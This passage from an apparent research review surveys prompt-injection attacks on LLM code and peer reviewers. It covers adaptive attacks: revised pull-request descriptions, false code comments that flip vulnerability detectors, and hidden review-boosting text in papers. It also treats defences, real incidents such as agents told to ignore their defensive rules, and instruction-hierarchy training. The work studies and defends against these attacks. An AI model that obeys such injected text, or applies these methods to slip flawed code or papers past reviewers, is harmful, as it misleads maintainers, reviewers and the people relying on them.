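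They then returned to the 17 changes that the tools had rejected with the first model-written description but approved after revision. For each, the model wrote ten new descriptions without seeing any reviews. For 7 of the 17 changes, at least one of the ten passed. The table combines these results, with some totals calculated from the published counts.

| Changes approved at least once | Claude Code (17) | CodeRabbit (16) | Both (33) |
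|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description, one review | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Neutral description, ten more reviews if rejected | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| First model-written description | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Ten further descriptions without feedback | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Up to ten revisions with feedback | 17 | 15 | 32 |

Feedback evidently helped, because revising with it got ten changes through review that fresh descriptions did not. The number could be nine, because the change that CodeRabbit never approved was not tested with fresh descriptions. But seven of the 17 successes credited to revision might also have come from writing more descriptions.

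The revised descriptions were also more reliable. When the researchers had the tools review each approved change five more times, one tool approved them again in 76% of reruns and the other in 66%. Among the approved descriptions written without feedback, the best passed three of its five reruns.

These reruns better show what would happen when the attacker submits the finished change to the real project. If the two rates apply to all 32 approved changes, a single submission would succeed for about 69% of the 33. With the neutral description, it would succeed for at most 18%. The difference is at least 51 points, which is large but well below the 85 points in the original comparison. An attacker could improve the odds by rerunning the review privately and submitting only a description that passes every time.

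### Removing the attacker's explanation

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested whether the tools would reject the same changes once the attacker's text was gone from the pull request's description, the commit message and the code comments.

| Text removed before the review | Approved by Claude Code (17) | Approved by CodeRabbit (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
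| Description and comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| Clean run, for comparison | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description restored the rejection for 16 of the 32 approved changes. It worked much better for Claude Code than for CodeRabbit, which still approved 11 changes. After removal of all three texts, both tools approved only the few changes they had approved without an attack.

CodeRabbit still passed one change when only its comments remained and another when only its commit message remained, so either could be enough for the attack to succeed. A defence that covers only the most obvious place for an explanation may therefore leave much of the attack intact.

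The attacker had no chance to adapt to these removals, so the results only show how well the new defence works against a fixed attack. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggest that an attacker could also hide misleading cues in function and branch names, which this defence leaves in place. Removal can also hurt honest contributors, since a reviewer may need their explanation to understand an unusual change.

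### Other rates in earlier versions

Earlier versions of the paper report figures other than 97%, because Alexopoulos and colleagues later changed both the tools and how they counted. One earlier version reports success for 17 of 17 vulnerabilities on Claude Code and doesn't include CodeRabbit. Another reports 15 of 17 on Claude Code and 12 of 34 on GitHub Copilot.

The 35% success rate against Copilot counts 12 of 34 changes as successes. Copilot clearly approved six of those 12, and its recommendation on the other six was unclear. Counting only clear approvals would halve the rate to 18%. The attack on Copilot also did not use the revision loop, so the lower rate doesn't show that Copilot would resist an adaptive attacker.

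The outcome for a single vulnerability can depend on the particular run. Developers of the shakapacker project had labelled one fix as a critical security fix in its commit message. In the version with 15 successes, Claude Code kept rejecting the attempt to undo that fix, and the researchers attributed this to the label. In the version with 17 successes, Claude Code approved the change after five revisions.

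The attacks were cheap. In that second version, model access for all 17 cost $19.36, and 14 of the changes passed within two revisions.

### Comments that answer the detector

Zixuan Wu and Cristina Nita-Rotaru built *ALIBI*, which revises code comments rather than pull request descriptions. Their attacker is a malicious coding agent that writes a new function with a deliberate flaw and adds a comment to stop an LLM detector from reporting it. The agent can't see the detector's internals but can query a private copy and read its explanations.

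The main experiment used null-pointer dereferences, in which a C or C++ program follows a pointer that may not point to anything. The researchers based their tasks on real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. An open model with 27 billion parameters wrote the flawed functions. The researchers kept the 125 that compiled, passed any available tests and, according to a second model, contained a real flaw.

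They attacked four detectors. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG looks up similar past vulnerabilities and uses GPT-4o mini to compare them with the new code. VulTrial uses GPT-4o in several roles: one argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it, and a review board decides.

For the fixed attack, the researchers placed one sentence above the flaw, falsely stating that the pointer was safe. For the adaptive attack, the agent used ten types of comment, such as a short note, an invented security analysis or a fake report from a testing tool. It wrote one comment of each type to counter the detector's reasoning, then revised each up to five times. The researchers also tested five types of comment on 70 functions with use-after-free flaws, where a program keeps using memory it has already released.

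| Detector | Fixed comment, null pointers | Adaptive attack, null pointers | Adaptive attack, use after free |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 12 of 114 (10.5%) | 112 of 115 (97.4%) | 59 of 62 (95.2%) |
| VulnLLM-R | 7 of 111 (6.3%) | 103 of 113 (91.2%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Vul-RAG | 3 of 115 (2.6%) | 106 of 111 (95.5%) | 49 of 67 (73.1%) |
| VulTrial | 17 of 98 (17.3%) | 105 of 105 (100%) | 55 of 55 (100%) |

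The successful comments usually made claims that the detector could not check because they were about code outside the function, such as that another part of the program always supplies a valid pointer. The detectors' designs sometimes helped the attacker. In half of the successful attacks on Vul-RAG, the comment changed the search results so that they no longer included the past vulnerability that had led to the original verdict. In 30% of the successful attacks on VulTrial, the accusing role still reported a problem, but the defending role cited the false comment and the board accepted its argument.

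### What ALIBI counts as a success

The rates in the table are flip rates, because Wu and Nita-Rotaru count only flaws that the detector found in the clean run. They are also any-of-k rates, because an attack on a flaw counts as successful if any type of comment works in any round. The attacker therefore has up to 60 attempts on each null-pointer flaw and up to 30 on each use-after-free flaw.

Excluding flaws that the detector had already missed makes little difference for null pointer flaws, because the detectors found 84% to 92% of them in the clean run. The attack changed 82% to 90% of the verdicts on all 125 functions. The exclusion matters more for use after free. VulnLLM-R found only 41 of the 70 flaws without an attack, so its 100% flip rate corresponds to a net change of 59 points. Vul-RAG has a lower flip rate of 73.1% but a larger net change of 70 points.

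A bigger concern is that an attacker who can retry until the verdict is favourable benefits from chance. At least some of VulTrial's verdicts change by chance, since it found 105 null-pointer flaws in the clean run for the adaptive attack and 98 in the clean run for the fixed comment, although the functions were the same. Chance is less likely to explain the result for OpenVul. It takes the majority verdict of eight answers, and the adaptive attack still changed 97.4% of its verdicts.

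Every function in the benchmark has a flaw, so the results can't show whether the comments made the detectors worse at telling safe code from vulnerable code or only less likely to flag any code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes related work by Shahriar and colleagues, who tested eight models on code with added information, such as an author's name or an earlier verdict. They concluded that such cues mainly affect how readily a model flags code. Similarly, the false assurance in the framing experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues reduced both correct detections and false alarms.

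### Variety and refinement

In *ALIBI*, the fixed comment changed 39 of 438 verdicts (9%) across the four detectors, while a short note written in response to the detector's reasoning changed 32% on its first attempt. Both were short claims that the code is safe, and each was tried once without revision, so most of the difference probably comes from fitting the claim to the detector's reasoning.

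The next table shows how much the attacker gained by using more types of comment and by revising them. The figures for all ten types are calculated from each detector's counts and rates.

| | First comments only | After up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 32% | 69% |
| All ten types | 72% | 96% |

Variety and refinement each raised the success rate by about 40 points on its own, and together they raised it further. The gain from refinement alone is probably somewhat overestimated, because the agent could see successful comments of other types while it revised the notes. Both methods also give the attacker more attempts, since trying all ten types takes ten queries and writing and revising one note takes up to six.

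Refinement helped more against some detectors than others. At least one of the first ten comments changed VulTrial's verdict in every case, so refinement could not raise the success rate. Against Vul-RAG, the first comments succeeded in 43.2% of cases, and refinement raised that to 95.5%.

The invented security analysis was the most successful type of comment, reaching 81.1% after revision. Fake reports from analysis tools and false information about how other code calls the function reached 70% to 74%, only slightly more than the short note. Fake test results were the weakest at 46.4%, partly because passing tests don't rule out a flaw, so a detector can reasonably discount them. Five types covered 99% of the cases in which any type succeeded, and an attacker using just those five needed about 30 queries to reach a success rate of around 90% or more on every detector.

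These results are compatible with Thornton's null result, although *Trusting the Tool* contrasts the two. Thornton used fixed comments, and the fixed comment in *ALIBI* mostly failed too. He also tested stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whereas the most capable model behind *ALIBI*'s detectors was GPT-4o. It is unclear how well revised comments would work on his models. The attacks on Claude Code show only that revised descriptions can mislead a reviewer based on the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

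### Defences against an adaptive attacker

Testing a defence only with attacks written for undefended systems can make it look stronger than it is. Wu and Nita-Rotaru first tested each defence with the comments they had written for the undefended detectors, then let the attacker revise those comments against that defence. Each cell in the table gives the success rate before revision, followed by the rate after it.

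| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% → 97.4% | 62.8% → 91.2% | 43.2% → 95.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 67.0% → 93.9% | 70.8% → 93.8% | 17.1% → 42.3% | 86.7% → 99.0% |
| Instruction to judge the code first | 51.3% → 91.3% | 65.5% → 92.9% | 24.3% → 48.6% | 90.5% → 100% |
| Separate analysis without comments | 18.3% → 49.6% | 0% → 0% | 35.1% → 49.5% | 60.0% → 96.2% |

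The instruction to judge the code first seemed to help OpenVul considerably against the old comments, but the attacker regained nearly all of the lost success by revising them. The models' reasoning often cited the instruction to distrust comments and later repeated the false claim as fact. Vul-RAG is an exception, since both instructions roughly halved the final success rate.

Thornton had some success with a similar warning, but his attacker did not adapt to it, so his result is comparable only to the first figures in the table. It does not show how well the warning would work against an attacker who knew about it.

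The defence in the last row first analyses the code with all comments removed, then gives that analysis to the detector along with the original code. It stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R but hardly protected VulTrial, because later roles in the debate could still read the attacker's comment and overturn the first analysis. A separate analysis helps only if the rest of the system doesn't let unverified claims override it.

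The most effective defense Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested was a filter, in which another model removes comments that it can't verify from the code. The attack got past this filter in 0.4% to 2.8% of cases. These rates are not comparable with the final figures in the table, because the attacker did not revise the comments against the filter. Each type of comment also appears to count as a separate case. With ten types per function, a rate of 2.8% could mean that at least one comment succeeds on up to 28% of functions.

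Researchers have found the same problem outside code review. *ALIBI* cites Zhan and colleagues (2025), who found that defences for LLM agents based on prompts or on a model's judgement can become much weaker when attackers optimise their text against them. Xie and colleagues' experiments with tool descriptions also suggest that tuning matters more against a well-defended target, since the handwritten description almost always failed on real products while the tuned ones often worked.

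### Revised instructions in papers

Revision seems less necessary against LLM reviewers of papers, at least when they have no defence. *Give a Positive Review Only*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, compares a fixed hidden instruction with one that an algorithm improves by testing it on a simulated reviewer. Both attacks often obtained the highest possible score from leading models, which left little room for revision to improve on the fixed text. Scores in Keuper's experiment similarly had little room to rise when the model was already generous.

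This differs sharply from the results for code review, where fixed text rarely worked. A code reviewer can catch a false claim if it contradicts what the code does, whereas a hidden request for a high score makes no claim to check. But some fixed instructions in papers also fail, as Collu and colleagues found with the preprint texts.

Adapting the attack mattered more once the reviewer had a defence. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, a simple detector for hidden instructions substantially reduced the attacks' success, but an attacker who adapted to the detector could partly evade it.

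## Evidence from deployed tools and real submissions

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew how many attacks they had made and how many had failed. Real attacks mostly come to light because a tool stopped them or because an author left the injected text in a public file. Reports of these cases rarely include how often the text reached a model or how often it changed the result, and calculating a success rate requires both counts.

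### Instructions in preprints

According to Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025), 17 preprints on arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI tools to give good reviews. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were usually one to three sentences long, in white or extremely small type.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden prompts by searching arXiv for typical phrases. Ten of the prompts were instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three prescribed the review in detail, including the trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven papers contained identical text, which Lin takes as a sign that the authors copied it from one another. The same searches found nothing on four other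 preprint sites, and a Google Scholar search in July 2025 found nothing in peer-reviewed papers.

Lin calls the 18 papers a lower bound. The search could find only known wordings in public files. An author could submit a paper with hidden text to a conference and post a clean copy online, so the search probably caught the authors who carelessly left the text in the public copy.

No success rate can be calculated for these instructions because nobody knows how many of the papers reached an LLM or how many reviews changed. An instruction could affect a review only if the reviewer gave the paper to an LLM and the model followed the instruction. Lin cites an estimate that AI tools had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences, so some of the papers may well have reached a model. But when Collu and colleagues tested instructions taken from real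 preprints on GPT-4o, they found no measurable effect, so the instructions may not have changed any reviews.

### The "lazy reviewers" defence

Authors who spoke to Nikkei Asia disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. An associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the hidden text in their co-authored paper inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A co-author at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The Waseda professor argued that many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, and that text normally read only by an AI is a check on those who use it anyway. Frustration with such reviewers seems to motivate some authors. Philosophy News interviewed one who started hiding instructions in papers after receiving a rejection that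 the author believed an LLM had written.

The defence is right that the text affects only reviewers who use an LLM, but Lin objects that a genuine trap would ask for something that reveals the LLM without helping the author, such as a review of a completely different paper. All 18 texts asked for a favourable review. If one of them works, the praise looks like any other praise, so it does not reveal that the reviewer used an LLM, and the author has little reason to complain. Other authors competing for the same places lose out. Lin still classifies the practice as a questionable research practice rather than misconduct, because the motives probably ranged from thoughtless copying to deliberate manipulation.

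### Rules and retractions

Conferences and publishers have since had to decide how to handle hidden instructions and the reviewers they target. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any LLM use, held them responsible for the output, and threatened penalties for false or misleading claims. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows organisers to reject a paper without review for unethical conduct and to give offenders' names to other conferences and journals on request.

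Journals' AI policies differ more widely. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI from peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Hidden text that targets a rule-breaking reviewer at one journal may therefore target a compliant one at another. Since 2026, the organisers of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence have used an LLM to give every paper a review, without a score, alongside the human ones. A conference that does this could at least count how often hidden text reaches a model, which is impossible when reviewers use chatbots in secret.

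Hidden instructions have also reached the published literature, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November. According to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), Taylor & Francis retracted an article from a biomechanics journal after its authors confirmed that they had inserted instructions for an AI reviewer. Their confirmation establishes who wrote the text and why, but not whether it got the paper published, since human reviewers may have accepted the paper on their own judgement.

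### Markers planted by organisers

Conference organisers can use the same technique to catch reviewers who use LLMs. They hide an instruction in each paper that tells an LLM to include a particular phrase in its review, and then search the submitted reviews for that phrase. Rao, Kumar and colleagues tested this method in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, presented at the Peer Review Congress. The phrase was a made-up citation, a technical term or a set opening sentence. They hid the instruction in ICLR papers as white text, through altered fonts or in another language.

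The main risk is accusing an innocent reviewer who happens to write the marker phrase. Rao and colleagues therefore choose the marker at random, which lets them calculate the chance of a coincidence without assuming anything about how people write reviews. They cap the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole collection at 1% or 0.1%, depending on the marker. In tests on 28,028 human-written reviews from ICLR 2021 and 10,022 from 2024, mixed with LLM-written ones, the method produced no false positives.

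The markers also withstood three countermeasures: rewriting the review with a second LLM, asking an LLM to look for hidden instructions, and removing the paper's last page. In the last case, the researchers had put the instruction elsewhere in the paper. Without countermeasures, the instruction worked best at the end of the last page. Torrielli and colleagues found that instructions meant to influence the verdict worked better near the beginning of a paper, so the best position may depend on the instruction's purpose.

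### ICML 2026

ICML used this method on all its 2026 submissions. The organisers report the results in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers worked under a policy that banned LLMs, and others could use LLMs to understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the second policy had to work under the ban.

For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. They checked every match by hand, partly to exclude reviewers who had noticed the instruction and merely mentioned it. They estimated a probability of 0.0001 that even one of the reviews written under the ban would lead to a false accusation.

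The ICML organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM had used one in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Of these reviewers, 51 had used one in more than half of their reviews. Each ICML paper must have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other submissions in return, and ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties could have their own papers rejected. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the organisers rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of submissions.

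These 795 reviews are the best evidence that hidden text in real papers can control what real reviewers submit. In each case, the text survived the conversion of the PDF, a model followed it, and a reviewer passed on the result without removing the phrases. However, the count doesn't give a success rate. Let L be the number of reviews for which someone broke the ban by giving the paper to an LLM, c the share of these in which the model included the phrases, and s the share of those in which the phrases were still there when the reviewer submitted the review. Then:

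L × c × s = 795

The organisers know only the product of L, c and s. Since s can't be greater than 1, models must have followed the instruction at least 795 times, but the compliance rate c depends on L, the number of times reviewers gave papers to an LLM. If they did so 1,000 times, the models complied in at least 79.5% of cases. If they did so 5,000 times, a compliance rate of 16% could have produced the same count.

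In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time. These controlled tests did not measure s. Agarwal and colleagues expect s to be well below 1, because a reviewer could edit the text or work around the marker, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. They think they may have caught only the most careless offenders.

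The 1% understates how often reviewers cheat when LLMs are banned, because its denominator includes reviews written under the permissive policy, when there was no ban to break. Adding the cases that the organisers missed would raise the share further.

An author who wants a better verdict also faces a harder task than the organisers did. The organisers needed the model to include two harmless phrases, which don't conflict with the reviewer's request and which a careless reviewer has no reason to remove. A demand for acceptance conflicts with the instruction to judge the paper, and the resulting review may look odd to a reviewer who has read even the abstract. The ICML figures show that hidden text can get through the whole process, but they don't measure how often it could change a decision.

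### Side effects at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS adopted the method of using hidden prompts to catch AI-written reviews in 2026, and it also forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots. It has published no counts. The organisers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the details without making the method less effective (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*).

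Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, initially rejected a paper because he wrongly thought its authors had planted the marker, a hidden instruction. He had seen it because he converts some papers to Word when he reviews them, which makes hidden text visible. He changed his mind only after finding another instruction in a second paper and reading about the practice online. Auer suspects that other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers say they have told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the paper.

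This also complicates any future count of cheating authors. In 2025, an instruction hidden in a preprint was good evidence that an author had put it there. A hidden instruction in a conference's review copy may now come from the organisers, so investigators have to examine its content. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, says that researchers there overwhelmingly supported the method. Auer objects that it treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on.

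### Attempts on code tools

Prompt injection attempts on code review tools are harder to find than hidden text in papers, because companies see them in private and decide what to publish. Cloudflare found a script full of notices to AI reviewers while investigating a surge in scripts that used its network to run proxy services. The notices stood out because there were so many, whereas a single discreet comment that fooled the detector would probably have gone unnoticed. Cloudflare does not report how many real scripts carried such comments or got past its models, so the only rates come from its later controlled experiment.

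A better-documented campaign ran from 27 February to 2 March 2026. A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, opened 16 pull requests and two issues (bug reports or feature requests) in projects belonging to six organisations. One target was Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Its engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the attack in *When an AI agent came knocking*.

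Both issues contained injected text aimed at an automated workflow in which Claude assigns new issues to the right team. In the first, the attacker told Claude to label every open issue, and in the second, about 14 minutes later, to alter the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The attacker evidently knew some of the workflow's defensive instructions, since the injected text included commands to ignore them. In its output, Claude identified both issues as attempts at manipulation, and it carried on with its usual task. Hamsen and colleagues add that a successful injection could not have reached any sensitive passwords or keys.

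InfoQ (2026) reports a third attempt from the same campaign. The attacker replaced another project's instruction file for Claude Code with text meant to manipulate Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection and began its review with a warning not to merge the change.

The campaign did succeed by other means. At Datadog, the attacker put a command in a file name, and an automated script executed it. This older kind of software attack doesn't involve fooling a language model. Datadog's own LLM-based code review tool flagged the pull request within seconds, but the command had already run. Counting every successful intrusion in this campaign as a prompt injection would therefore misrepresent how models performed.

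All three injections failed, an observed success rate of 0%. Even if they had been independent trials of one attack on one system, three failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, the upper limit at the 95% confidence level. But they used different texts, and two had a different target from the third.

Hamsen and colleagues also quote much larger tests to warn other developers. They take the figure for Opus 4.6 from its system card, Anthropic's report on the model, and give two other figures for comparison. None of the three was measured at Datadog. All are any-of-k rates, so the last column gives the average success rate per attempt that each implies if attempts are independent.

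| Model | Attempts | At least one success | Average per attempt, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 21.7% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 40.7% | 0.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 58.4% | 8.4% |

The true averages are higher if some targets are easier than others. At the minimum rates in the table, two attempts would both fail 84% of the time against Haiku and more than 98% of the time against the other two models. Datadog's experience is therefore expected with any of the three models, and it is little evidence that an attacker who keeps trying would fail.

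### Proofs of concept

Security researchers also publish proofs of concept, or working demonstrations of an attack on a real product. In 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, showed that text planted in an open-source library could cause Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run a hostile program when a user asked them to check the library's security. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, showed that instructions hidden in an image could steer a coding agent.

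A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible on a particular version with particular settings. The AI Now Institute demonstrated its attack on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5, in modes where the software decides which commands need a person's approval. The researchers wrote the attack text for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models, so the weakness is not limited to one model.

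A demonstration can't show how often an attack works. The AI Now Institute says it repeated its attacks "numerous times, with success", which could describe ten successes in ten runs or ten in forty. It warns that results may vary because the models don't always behave the same way and the companies can change their products at any time. Researchers also revise a demonstration until it works, and the failed attempts don't normally appear in the result.

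The same report mentions a cruder text that had mixed results. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java programs, added an instruction telling coding agents to delete the tests and code that used jqwik. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. The AI Now Institute's text, by contrast, worked on Claude Code without openly ordering it to run the hostile program. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that current defences depend largely on recognising familiar attacks, though two cases can't establish it.

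The AI Now Institute argues that developers can't fix the flaw in the model itself, and that some variation of its attack may always succeed against any model. Its demonstration is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since four models tested in one year are weak evidence about future ones. A single demonstrated success may still be reason enough for an organisation not to let an agent run commands on code from strangers, because one hostile program can do lasting damage. To compare two agents, or the same agent before and after an update, researchers would have to run the same attack text a set number of times on each and publish the failed attempts as well.

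## Experiments that change one factor at a time

Most published success rates can't be compared directly, because the studies differ in several ways at once. A few experiments change one thing, such as the model or the wording of the injected text, and keep the rest the same. Nearly all of these experiments concern paper review.

### Twelve models and the same hidden command

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed the papers with and without a short command at the top to disregard earlier instructions and write only a positive review. The researchers hid the command by altering the PDF's font, which determines the shape displayed for each stored character code. A human reader sees a copyright notice where text-extraction software finds the command.

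For each model, the researchers looked only at papers it had scored below 8 out of 10 in the clean run. The table shows how many of these rose to 8 or above under attack. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the papers that rose as a share of all the ICLR 2025 papers.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 | Share of all ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
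| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.8% | 57.7% | 12.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 7.6% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% | 3.0% |
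| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 37.5% | 1.0% |

The gap between models depends on whether success is measured as a share of low-scoring papers or of all papers. On ICLR 2025, the attack promoted 65.3% of the low-scoring papers with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.0% with GPT-5 mini. But Gemini had already given about 86% of the papers an 8 or more, so few were low-scoring. As shares of all papers, the rates are 9.3% and 6.4%. Llama had so few low-scoring papers (38 across the three conferences) that its rates mean little.

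Under attack, the three GPT-5 models raised their scores for 7% to 22% of low-scoring papers, compared with 73% to 79% for the three Gemini models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant as the GPT-5 models. The GPT-5 models also score papers more strictly than Gemini does, so their papers may need a larger increase to reach an 8, but this doesn't explain why so few of their scores rose at all.

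OpenAI's newer models resisted this command better. Across all three conferences, the promotion rate fell from 67% for GPT-4o mini to 44% for GPT-4.1 mini, 8% for GPT-5 mini and 0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Google's models showed no such trend, although the newest came out almost a year after the oldest, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its resistance.

A promotion also doesn't always turn a rejection into an acceptance. The review prompts described a score of 6 as an acceptance for ICLR and a 7 as an acceptance for NeurIPS, so some of the "low-scoring" papers were already rated as acceptances.

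An attack success rate from one set of papers may not hold for another, even with the same model and the same injected text. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 91.9% on ICLR 2023 papers to 25.8% on ICLR 2025 papers, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 57.7% to 12.4%. The prompts for the two years were identical apart from the date, so the rating scale can't have caused the drop. The hidden command was probably still in the 2025 files, because the Gemini models' rates barely changed. Li and colleagues don't explain the drop.

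GPT-5 mini's low rates are also hard to reconcile with Keuper's experiment, in which a short text made the model accept every paper. Keuper put his text directly before the paper in the user's message and combined praise with a request for high scores. Li and colleagues used a command to disregard instructions, one of the best-known forms of prompt injection, and GPT-5 mini may have learned to recognise it. This is a guess, because nobody has tested both texts in the same setup, but it fits Ye and colleagues' view that models mostly resist attacks they recognise.

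### Training models to rank instructions by source

According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers began training models to rank instructions by source in 2024, when they trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between three levels of instruction. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later OpenAI version with four levels. The system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools such as a web search.

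They define the rule with two sets of answers. B contains the answers that the higher-priority instructions allow, and C contains those that would satisfy a lower-priority instruction. If the sets overlap, the model should choose an answer that is in both. Otherwise, it should ignore the lower-priority instruction and choose from B.

The researchers trained GPT-5 mini on simple tasks with a fixed rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. For each task, an attacking model wrote a conflicting message and revised it using the trained model's answers. A short program checked whether the trained model followed the rule. The tasks also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

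Because they compared the same model before and after training, their results isolate the effect of the training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Injections resisted, OpenAI's internal benchmark | 44% | 100% |
| Injections resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Success rate per human attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |
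| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The internal benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, many of which try to make an agent take harmful actions such as sending malicious emails. The human attackers could revise their texts and earned a bounty for succeeding. The drop from 36.2% to 11.7% happened even though they made more attempts, averaging 33 per task before the training and 52 after it. But their tasks were of the same types as the training tasks, which favours the trained model. An automated attacker that Guo and colleagues trained against the improved model also became more successful over time.

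This training may explain why the GPT-5 models resisted the hidden command in papers. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that GPT-5's system card ranks sources of instructions in a chain of command, and that developers usually enforce such a ranking through dedicated training. But the version of GPT-5 mini that Guo and colleagues started with resisted only 44% of the attacks on the internal benchmark, so any earlier training of this kind had left it vulnerable to most of them. They didn't test paper review, and nobody has published a comparison of how the same model reviews with and without this training.

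Ranking instructions might also help less in peer review than in the tasks that Guo and colleagues used. If an application puts the paper's text in the user's message, as Keuper did, hidden text in the paper has the same rank as the user's instructions. Even if the application labels the paper as tool output, the rule doesn't clearly exclude a request for a high score. If the reviewer asks for a rating from 1 to 10, a 10 complies with both that request and the hidden text. To resist the hidden text, the model has to interpret the reviewer's request as one for an honest rating.

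The training results from Guo and colleagues weaken the case for Keuper's suggestion that models which follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates the ability to follow an instruction from the ability to decide which of two conflicting instructions should prevail. A model can be good at both, and the training improved the second with little loss in the model's general abilities.

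### Wording, position and repetition

Li and colleagues also varied the hidden text, using Gemini 3 Flash and the low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023. The table shows how often the score rose and how often it reached 8 or higher.

| Factor | Version | Score rose | Reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Asks for praise and names the top score | 100% | 100% |
| | Asks for a positive review | 84.8% | 77.2% |
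| | Asks for strengths and top confidence | 82.3% | 72.2% |
| | Asks for a positive review and tells the model to disregard earlier instructions | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| | Asks for no criticism | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| Position | Top of the paper | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| | First quarter | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| | Middle | 58.2% | 48.1% |
| | Bottom | 91.1% | 87.3% |
| Repetition | Once | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| | Three times | 46.8% | 43.0% |
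| | Five times | 51.9% | 44.3% |
| | Seven times | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| | Nine times | 50.6% | 45.6% |

Wording had the largest effect, with a gap of 68 points between the best and worst versions. Position made a difference of up to 39 points, and repetition only 8. These gaps depend partly on which versions the researchers chose to test. If they had not tested the request for no criticism, the gap for wording would have been 33 points, smaller than the gap for position.

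The most successful wording requested a high score, which was exactly what the researchers counted. The request for no criticism could affect the score only indirectly. It also reduced the number of listed weaknesses in only 36.7% of reviews, though the review prompt asked for three to five weaknesses, which may have limited the reduction.

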